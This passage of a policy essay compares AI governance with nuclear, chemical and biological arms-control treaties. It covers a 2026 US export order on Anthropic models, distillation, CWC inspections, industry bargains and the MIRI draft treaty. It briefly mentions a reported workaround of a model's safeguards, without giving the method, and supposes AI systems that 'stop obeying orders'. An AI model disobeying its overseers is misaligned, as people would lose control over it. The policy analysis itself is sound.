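Thirteen months later the same administration controlled two AI models in a different way. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)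 reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might use the models.

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the apparent reason for the directive as a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said a demonstration of the method had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

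The order's legal basis was uncertain because Anthropic had not sent its weights to anyone; users only typed questions and received answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is skeptical of the argument that access amounts to a transfer because users could train a copy from the answers. It points out that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

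On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

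The episode showed that a government can cut off access to a privately held model within hours, faster than any inspector could recall uranium from customers around the world. This worked only because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled and the company obeyed the order. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would have achieved almost nothing.

It also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Nuclear exporters have had the same problem. Iran has long defended its enrichment programme partly on the grounds that foreign suppliers failed to deliver fuel after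 its 1979 revolution.

### Distillation and published weights

Even if nobody steals or publishes a model's weights, a rival can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Selling electricity from a nuclear reactor carries no similar risk, because customers cannot extract plutonium from electricity.

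According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by systematically questioning them. In September 2026, the US government also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

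Nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much of their progress came from distillation. If most of it did, American companies could slow these rivals by detecting bulk questioning of their models and closing the accounts responsible, but that would change little if Chinese engineers did most of the work themselves. Either way, distillation still requires chips for training, so chip controls slow it without preventing it.

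In December 2026, the best models with published weights were Chinese and were some months behind the leading public models. American companies also had stronger models they had not released. Controlling American weights alone therefore delays the spread of a dangerous capability only until a Chinese developer matches it and publishes the weights. A treaty that covered the publication of weights could lengthen the delay, but only if China joined.

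### Using the delay

If controls can only delay the spread of dangerous models, the main question is how governments should use the extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that they should use it to build defences. She was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding technical safeguards.

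Toner distinguishes between controlling access to the frontier and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The frontier keeps moving, and reaching it takes ever more chips, so chip controls can limit how many developers get there. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

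Toner writes that often only a couple of years separate a task that needs a world-class cluster from one that a laptop with a gaming chip can do. The arithmetic supports this trend, though it may be slower than Toner suggests. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take 7.6 years before eight chips could do the 32,500-chip run described above. At a tenfold rate, it would take 3.6 years. Faster chips and distillation would shorten both periods, and people who only want to run a published model do not have to wait.

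Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks better, and help power and water companies fix their software. Toner also supports better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do and limited delays in publishing new models, because both lengthen the buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling who gets AI becomes harder as more companies develop it.

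A government that accepted this argument would also have to decide what its chip controls are for. Toner told Wiblin in an interview that people in US policy had reached very little agreement on this. Controls meant to keep China permanently behind fail once Chinese companies catch up, while controls meant to give vaccine makers an extra year succeed if the vaccine makers get that year and use it.

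The main difficulty with relying on a buffer is that it may be too short. The fastest vaccine development in history, for COVID-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Replacing old control systems in power stations takes years. If published models trail the frontier by only months, governments would have to begin most of the work before they knew exactly which threat was coming. Toner accepts that very fast progress could defeat the strategy, and that the strategy protects much less against loss of control than against misuse.

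Commenters on Toner's essay raised other objections. One asked why governments should not slow AI development itself if they could coordinate at all. Another worried that a society that had let dangerous models spread might be unable to restrict them again. That worry is well founded for weights, because a government can relax a ban on publication whenever its defences are ready, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

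## Can a treaty between states govern what private companies build?

A ban on publishing model weights would have to bind companies, because they own nearly all the weights that worry governments, but companies cannot join a treaty. Critics often raise this objection to using the weapons treaties as a model, pointing out that governments built the atomic bomb, while companies build frontier AI, sell it to the public and employ most of the experts.

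Private companies worked on the atomic bomb too, so the contrast with AI is slightly overdrawn. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. But the US government owned the reactors and the plutonium, and American companies could not own enriched uranium or plutonium until 1964. AI companies do own their models, and they choose most of their customers.

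The CWC is a better test than the NPT because the chemical industry was large, private and international long before negotiations began, and it handles most of the chemicals that inspectors look for.

### How the convention reaches a factory

Suppose a company in Ohio makes 15 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that chemists can also turn into mustard gas. The company is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), so the treaty applies to it through the US government.

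Each party must name a national authority, an office that represents it to the OPCW. In the United States this is the State Department, while BIS deals with industry. The government also needs a law that requires companies to cooperate. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass that law until October 1998, and companies first filed their declarations in 2000. For about three years, the convention bound the United States but placed almost no duties on its chemical industry.

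The Ohio company must report its production because it makes more than one tonne a year. It tells BIS how much thiodiglycol it made, used and sold abroad, and the government sends the figures to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The company also declares its plans for the following year.

Because the plant makes more than 10 tonnes, OPCW inspectors may visit it. They must give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay up to 96 hours. They tour the plant with government escorts, compare its records with the declaration, and check that nobody is making mustard gas. If they want a sample, the plant's own staff take it. If the company refuses them entry, the US government can ask a court for a warrant.

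Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants that make only ordinary organic chemicals get five days' notice of an inspection, which can last no more than 24 hours. Each country's yearly limit on inspections of these plants and those that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, combined, is three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. The United States has about 525 ordinary plants, so even if all 20 inspections went to them, each would be inspected about once every 26 years on average. Inspection on this scale may deter a company from misusing its plant, but it can't provide continuous supervision.

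### Protecting trade secrets

Wasil and colleagues consider the trade-off between transparency and security one of the main problems for any AI agreement. The CWC's drafters dealt with it in detail. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last beyond their employment, and the organisation classifies the information it receives. Inspectors can analyse samples at the plant with software that shows only matches to chemicals relevant to the convention, so they need not learn the recipe for a new drug. In the most intrusive inspections, the host may cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

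These protections seem to have worked. The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 industry inspections, and no major theft of trade secrets by an inspector has become public. The American drug industry helped to argue against the BWC protocol on the grounds that companies cannot tolerate foreign inspectors, and the OPCW's record weakens that argument.

The United States still kept some protections. Its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no party that right, and the Senate insisted that inspectors' samples stay in the country. A government that made these exceptions for pesticide plants would probably demand wider ones for AI companies.

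Some of the CWC's methods would transfer well to AI. Software that tells inspectors only whether a sample matches a listed chemical resembles the secure tests in which inspectors see a model's answers but not its weights. Covering equipment during inspections would be less useful, because an AI company's most valuable secrets are often what an inspector would need to examine. A chemical inspector can confirm that a plant makes no mustard gas without learning how it makes its pesticides, but an AI inspector might have to read the training code to learn whether a training run broke a rule.

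### Criminal law and Bond v. United States

The CWC requires states to pass criminal laws, and an American case showed how awkward that duty can be. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and spread them on Haynes's car door, letterbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes noticed the chemicals on most occasions and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb.

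Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the CWC, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The law's wording seemed to cover her, since she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose the convention does not permit. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn her conviction.

Six justices held that the statute did not apply to Bond. States normally prosecute local assaults, and these justices would not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless it clearly said so. The other three thought the statute plainly covered Bond, but that the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish her under it. The majority did not decide that constitutional question, so it left in place a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, under which Congress can pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it would otherwise lack the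 power.

*Bond* is a small obstacle to an AI treaty. Leading AI companies sell across state and national borders, so Congress could regulate them under its ordinary power over commerce. The case matters more for rules on individual users. If Congress copied a broad purpose test into law, courts might read it more narrowly than the treaty's other parties did, especially if prosecutors applied it to minor conduct, such as a teenager asking a model how to make itching powder.

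Free speech protections could be a bigger problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment also protects published model weights, which people cannot read as they read code. The CWC's drafters did not have this problem, because the chemicals it covers, such as thiodiglycol, are not considered speech.

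### Why the chemical industry agreed

The chemical industry helped design the system. Company representatives advised negotiators in Geneva and publicly supported a worldwide ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra. Several governments held trial inspections at working plants before the text was final, so managers could see what a visit would involve and object to particular rules.

Companies had good reasons to help. They made almost no money from chemical weapons, and Iraq's use of Western ingredients had embarrassed the industry. They also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty, because from 2000 its parties could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, estimated that staying out could cost US companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The association's support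 helped the treaty win Senate approval by 74 votes to 26.

AI companies share some of these motives. An attack planned with a company's model would ruin its reputation, and one set of international rules would be easier to follow than dozens of national ones. Some company heads are asking for regulation. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had called for "five central elements" in AI legislation.

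In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that wants to slow down therefore has a reason to favour rules that also bind its rivals.

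The relevance of the chemical precedent depends on what the treaty restricts. A ban on helping people make nerve agents would have little effect on AI companies' business, and Resolution 1540 already requires governments to outlaw such help. Companies would probably support the ban for the same reasons that chemical companies supported the CWC. A cap on training would stop AI companies from building their next product, whereas the CWC did not stop most chemical companies from developing theirs.

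Industries have occasionally accepted that kind of loss. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, fought regulation for years, then supported an international agreement and promised in 1988 to stop making the gases. It expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. However, a rule that let them sell such models once the models passed safety tests would cost them less than a fixed cap.

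### A few very large companies

The OPCW oversees thousands of industrial sites, while a handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, which should make inspection easier. An agency could station inspectors permanently at every leading AI company, which the OPCW could never afford to do at every chemical plant.

It also gives each company more political power. The 32,500 H100 chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $975 million, excluding buildings and power. That is more than six times what the IAEA spent on all verification in 2022. Companies that can afford this can also afford lobbyists and lawyers, and can pay engineers far more than an inspectorate could. The OPCW recruits chemists with industrial experience and normally limits their service to seven years. A similar AI agency would lose people to the companies it inspected, and an inspector who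 hoped to work for one of them might hesitate to criticise it.

AI companies also change their products much faster. The Ohio plant may use the same process for decades, so an annual declaration describes it well. AI companies can update their models every month, so an annual declaration sent up to 90 days after the end of the year would describe many models that customers had already stopped using. An AI treaty would need a report for each large training run and major release, or inspectors on site during the work.

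Governments are also important customers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of its contract, and that OpenAI signed a contract a day later to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems.

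A government that buys from several companies has some leverage over each, because it can move its business to a rival. But a ministry that relies on a model will not want a regulator to withdraw it suddenly, or a foreign inspector to learn how it works. The CWC's drafters faced less of this problem, since most chemical plants had no role in their countries' weapons programmes.

### Laboratories as security actors

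In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call frontier AI laboratories "powerful actors" that can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. A laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary in Arms Control Today, governments, AI firms and security experts must shape the technology together before present choices limit future ones.

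This fairly describes decisions about releasing models, since no government can reverse the publication of weights. Few private companies have been able to spread a danger so widely. A chemical company could sell a dangerous ingredient to the wrong buyer, but it could not give everyone in the world an unlimited supply.

Companies need not negotiate as equals with governments. The chemical industry influenced the Chemical Weapons Convention a great deal without signing it or voting on it. Companies know best which tests are practical and which rules would expose their secrets, but they have an interest in weak limits, or in limits that hurt smaller rivals more. Governments can still overrule a company that keeps its weights private, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

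Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, objects that AI companies do not answer to the existing treaty system. Sofi cites Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, whose job would include stopping a model from helping someone make a nerve agent. Hiring such a person is sensible, and chemical companies employ compliance staff too, but those staff apply rules that a legislature wrote, and a government office checks their work. Much of the equivalent work at an AI company is applying rules that the company wrote and can change.

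### How the United States binds its companies

The US government has begun adding outside checks, mostly without legislation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with the AI industry. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House task force that set the auditor deadline, the "Super Intelligence Force", was already overseeing most of the companies outside China that a treaty would need to cover.

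Outside auditors are better than companies checking themselves, but an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. This conflict became notorious when Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, work for an organisation that governments fund. The AI companies' auditors will start a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so at first they may have to choose their own measures.

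The Accord does not have the force of a statute, though companies may not feel free to ignore it. The Center for American Progress calls the government's related programme for testing models "voluntary" in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to other developers. Such pressure can work quickly, but it is a weak basis for a treaty, because another government could not rely on an American promise about AI companies if the companies' duties depended on what one president was willing to threaten.

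*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for firmer rules that Congress is considering: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require a licence before any advanced model is released. None would override stronger state laws. A federal regulator like this could serve as the national authority for an AI treaty, much as BIS handles the chemical industry, so Congress could put most of the domestic arrangements in place before any treaty existed.

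*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American paper from November 2026, proposes treating AI as the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, with safeguards that become stricter as the danger increases. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

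Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check each model's safeguards during development. The paper takes this idea from the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. They could face civil penalties for knowingly hiding serious risks or recklessly ignoring warnings.

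Permanent examiners suit AI better than the CWC's occasional visits, since they could keep up with models that change every month. The hazard levels are harder to copy. The Energy Department assigns its nuclear categories mainly by how much radioactive material a facility holds, and biosafety levels depend largely on which organism a laboratory studies. An AI hazard level would have to depend on tests of what a model can do, which are still immature. The plan also covers only American companies and includes no way to show a foreign government that the examiners are doing their job.

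### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to connect national regulators to an international agreement. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify that each country's regulation met them. It would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with leading laboratories would not have to let foreign officials see its most sensitive technology. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

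Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. If a regulator ignored a company that skipped its safety tests, the whole country could lose its certificate, and every AI company there would lose customers. Certification could require a country to have these trade laws. Enforcement would then happen by default unless governments acted together to stop it, whereas most treaties require joint action to punish a violation.

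Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. In May 2021, for example, the United States decided that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards, lowered the country's safety rating, and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. This gave every Mexican airline a reason to want a better regulator, whether or not the airline had done anything wrong. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in September 2023.

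Mexico needed access to a much larger market. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and few countries could cut off either one without seriously harming their own economies. European governments, for example, would struggle to ban American AI services that their own companies use every day. The threat of losing market access would work best on smaller countries that wanted to attract AI developers with lax rules. It would work on the United States or China only if most other large economies acted together.

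Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the widest version of the import ban, because they could not tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified country's model to design a car's brakes. A ban on AI services and chips would be easier to enforce, because there are fewer sellers and the transactions leave records. The CWC's trade rules are similarly narrow, covering listed chemicals but not everything that factories make with them.

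Certification would give less assurance than the OPCW's system, because the international body would mostly inspect regulators, and a government might tell its regulator to be lenient with a company it wanted to win the AI race. The international body could reduce this risk by sending its own staff to watch a sample of national inspections, though this would somewhat reduce secrecy.

Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence work. They expect agreement on military AI to be slower and harder, so starting with civilian AI makes sense. But a company may train one model and sell versions of it to both the public and an army. A government could then exempt a favoured company by giving it a defence contract, unless certification covered the original training run regardless of the customer.

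## Would states accept for AI the bargains behind these treaties?

A treaty that covered military AI would require the United States and China to limit a technology that both expect to make them stronger. By contrast, great powers gave up little that they needed under the NPT, the BWC and the CWC, and smaller countries got something in return.

### Why each treaty was possible

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) names deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for both the IAEA and the NPT. States had already seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and negotiations on the NPT began in earnest less than three years later.

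The superpowers also had a more selfish interest in the treaty, because every new nuclear state would weaken their influence and give them another arsenal to worry about. Soviet leaders especially feared a West German bomb, and the talks made little progress until the United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with shared nuclear missiles. The two countries gave up little under the treaty, since they could keep building weapons, and their combined arsenals grew until the mid-1980s.

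Non-nuclear states accepted the NPT because they got peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb. West Germany and Japan also had American protection. Even so, the non-nuclear states were wary enough to limit the treaty to 25 years, and the parties made it permanent only in 1995. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that the system worked because it was central to the foreign policy of the great powers, who protected countries that complied and threatened those that did not.

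Biological weapons were easier to give up because armies had little use for them. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". A ban also denied poorer countries a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. Governments signed the BWC without inspectors because they did not think a violation would seriously threaten them.

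Chemical weapons had substitutes too. By the late 1980s the superpowers had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones, and their soldiers had masks and suits that made gas less effective. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. In 1991, soon after a coalition defeated Iraq without using gas, President George H. W. Bush promised that once a global ban took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons even to retaliate for a chemical attack.

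Countries without nuclear weapons had more reason to keep chemical ones. Egypt has long linked its refusal to join the CWC to Israel's nuclear arsenal, and Syria joined only when threatened with American air strikes.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to put atomic energy under international control. The offer began with a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspection alone, because it thought that rival nations would argue endlessly over which nuclear work was acceptable and that inspectors could not settle these arguments. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run all the dangerous plants.

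The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and barred any country from vetoing it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union replied within days that countries should ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and a majority of mostly American allies could have voted to punish it. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

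The Soviet refusal only partly explains the nuclear arms race, although *Harnessing AI Risk*, a proposal for new global AI institutions, blames it. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that President Harry Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that they soon would. Because Truman expected to keep the US monopoly, he had little reason to offer better terms.

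The same problem would arise if the United States offered China a freeze while American companies were ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A small gap should make agreement easier. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology becomes, because a truce preserves the existing balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise think limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead.

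### Does frontier AI have a substitute?

Emery-Xu and colleagues listed arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear case in which major powers had agreed to limit work on a powerful military technology unless a substitute already existed.

Several treaties besides the BWC look like exceptions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. It also restricts deployment, which is easier to see and to reverse than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well enough to change the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew in 2002, once such defences looked more practical. The CWC binds the great powers and subjects them to inspection, but by 1993 they had other weapons for the same jobs.

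This record is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Few technologies have been as powerful as nuclear weapons, so states have had few chances to set a precedent. It is also easy to decide afterwards that a country did not need a weapon it gave up. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the most powerful warships of their day. One could call the treaty a counterexample, or dismiss it because navies still had cruisers, submarines and aircraft.

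The obvious substitute for frontier AI is weaker AI. Under a cap on new models, armies could still use existing ones to translate documents, plan supplies and steer drones. Whether that would satisfy them depends on how much a better model adds. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their warheads because, once each could survive an attack and strike back, one more warhead added little. If AI reached a similar plateau, the great powers would give up little by accepting a cap. But if each generation of models could reliably defeat the last, no government would regard the older generation as a substitute.

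Governments might also accept limits if they thought the technology would endanger its owner, as biological weapons can. An AI system that might stop obeying orders is of little use to a military, so leaders who took loss of control seriously would have a selfish reason to stop developing such systems, even without a substitute. But experts disagree widely about that risk, and leaders who doubted it would see only the military advantage.

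### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's founders made the best-known proposal for an AI inspectorate in 2023. That May, The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, also called for an international AI safety body. Mary Robinson, then the group's chair, compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945. She and Ahmet Üzümcü drew on the nuclear record again in an article in September 2026.

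Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General, has also called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said the United States and China must reach an agreement on AI and should cooperate rather than compete. She acknowledged that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries have a veto.

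The bargain behind the IAEA does not transfer easily to AI. Many countries joined the agency to get reactors, training and fuel, and its inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. An AI agency would have to send most of its inspectors to the United States and China, where the leading companies are. Both countries do accept OPCW inspections of their chemical plants, but neither expected to need chemical weapons again.

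An AI agency could start with less. At the Security Council on 24 November 2026, António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, shared ways to verify risks, and credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

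The IAEA also grew in stages. It opened in 1957 but got the right to inspect all peaceful nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons only through the NPT, more than a decade later. An AI agency could likewise build up staff and testing methods before it had any power to inspect, but dangerous models might arrive before it got that power.

### An adapted NPT

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that, of the multilateral approaches to powerful military technology, only non-proliferation has a strong historical precedent. Under their version, "NPT+", a few leading powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and stop it from spreading. Everyone else would receive economic benefits in return.

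Great powers would accept limits on the spread of frontier AI more easily than a cap on their own development, because such limits protect their lead. The limits would also need less intrusive checks, since governments can track chips crossing a border more easily than they can see what a rival does with its own chips. Cheating would also matter less, just as a tenth country getting nuclear weapons would change the balance of power much less than the first did.

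Deciding which states get privileged status would be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The NPT gave that status to the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before its cut-off date, but no comparable event separates AI powers from other states. If only the United States and China qualified, Britain, France and Russia would lose the privileged position they have under the NPT. If all five qualified, India, Japan and others would ask why they had been left out.

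Excluded countries would also complain that the arrangement divides the world into haves and have-nots. India has made this complaint about the NPT for decades, and Indian officials have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that there is probably no way to keep such a system from stratifying the world. The division already exists in part. An article from the National University of Singapore that argues for an international AI agency warns of widening gaps in computing power, data, talent and bargaining power.

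The leading powers could compensate the others by letting them use advanced models over the internet without giving them the weights. That would be safer than exporting reactors, but a weaker promise. The American order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models within hours. A government that had given up its own AI programme in exchange for access would want a guarantee against such a cutoff, and it is hard to see who could enforce one against the United States.

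More generous sharing is also risky. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point to "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. They note that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They say Claude largely wrote the section containing this warning, but India's 1974 test, which relied on Canadian and American nuclear aid, supports the warning.

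*IAEA Solution* (2022) uses a mathematical model to study when a leader can secure a follower's restraint by sharing part of its technology. It finds that this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, probably because help might let a close rival overtake the leader, while a distant rival poses too little threat to justify sharing. China may be too close to the leader for this kind of deal, and most other countries too far behind.

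An adapted NPT would also leave the United States and China free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation could be enough if AI became safer as it advanced and nobody was tempted to take risks for further gains. If the temptation remained, the system would only reduce the number of countries taking those risks.

### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest reviving the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report. A single international body would develop the most advanced AI and control the chips it requires. Inspectors would not have to judge whether each country's training runs were acceptable, because no country would be allowed the hardware for a large one.

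They suggest several ways to make such a body less frightening. Its computers could require digital keys from several governments to start a training run. It could also put its data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them if another country seized control. Because AI development may favour the biggest developer, a well-funded monopoly might get so far ahead that rivals would not try to catch up.

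All these ideas leave the central problem of 1946 unsolved. The United States would have to hand its lead to a body it did not control, and China would have to trust that Washington had not kept a secret copy. Smaller countries might fear that the great powers would capture the body and exclude them. Private ownership of the leading models is another obstacle. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, non-proliferation or verified limits is most feasible. Judging by the historical record, a monopoly looks the least likely.

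### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the most detailed attempt to write an AI treaty modelled on weapons agreements. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. Parties would have to treat any unauthorised training above the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to judge motives, whereas the BWC and CWC require such judgments.

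A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban. Within 120 days, countries would have to find their larger groups of AI chips, move them to declared sites and send the agency a register of them. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy chips only under supervision. Chip factories that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

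| Part of the draft | Model | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conference, council and technical staff | OPCW | The staff could tighten limits at once in an emergency |
| Membership of the council | IAEA Board of Governors | Reserves five of 15 seats for the Security Council's permanent members |
| Basic duty | NPT, Article I | Adds a duty to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable action against development elsewhere |
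| Challenge inspections | CWC | Access within 24 hours, but only if a majority of the council approves |
| Trade with non-parties | NPT, Article III | Refuses them AI chips by default |
| Enforcement | Security Council action | Authorises parties to use sabotage or force |

The draft's rule on challenge inspections is weaker than the CWC's in one respect, since a CWC inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Most of the other changes make the draft stricter than the treaties it is modeled on.

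The trade rule in the MIRI draft would give countries a strong reason to join. The NPT lets exporters sell nuclear material to a country outside the treaty if the IAEA can inspect the material there. The MIRI draft would normally bar countries outside the treaty from buying AI chips or the machines to make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Taiwan makes most of the best chips but has little formal diplomatic recognition, so the draft suggests an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants.

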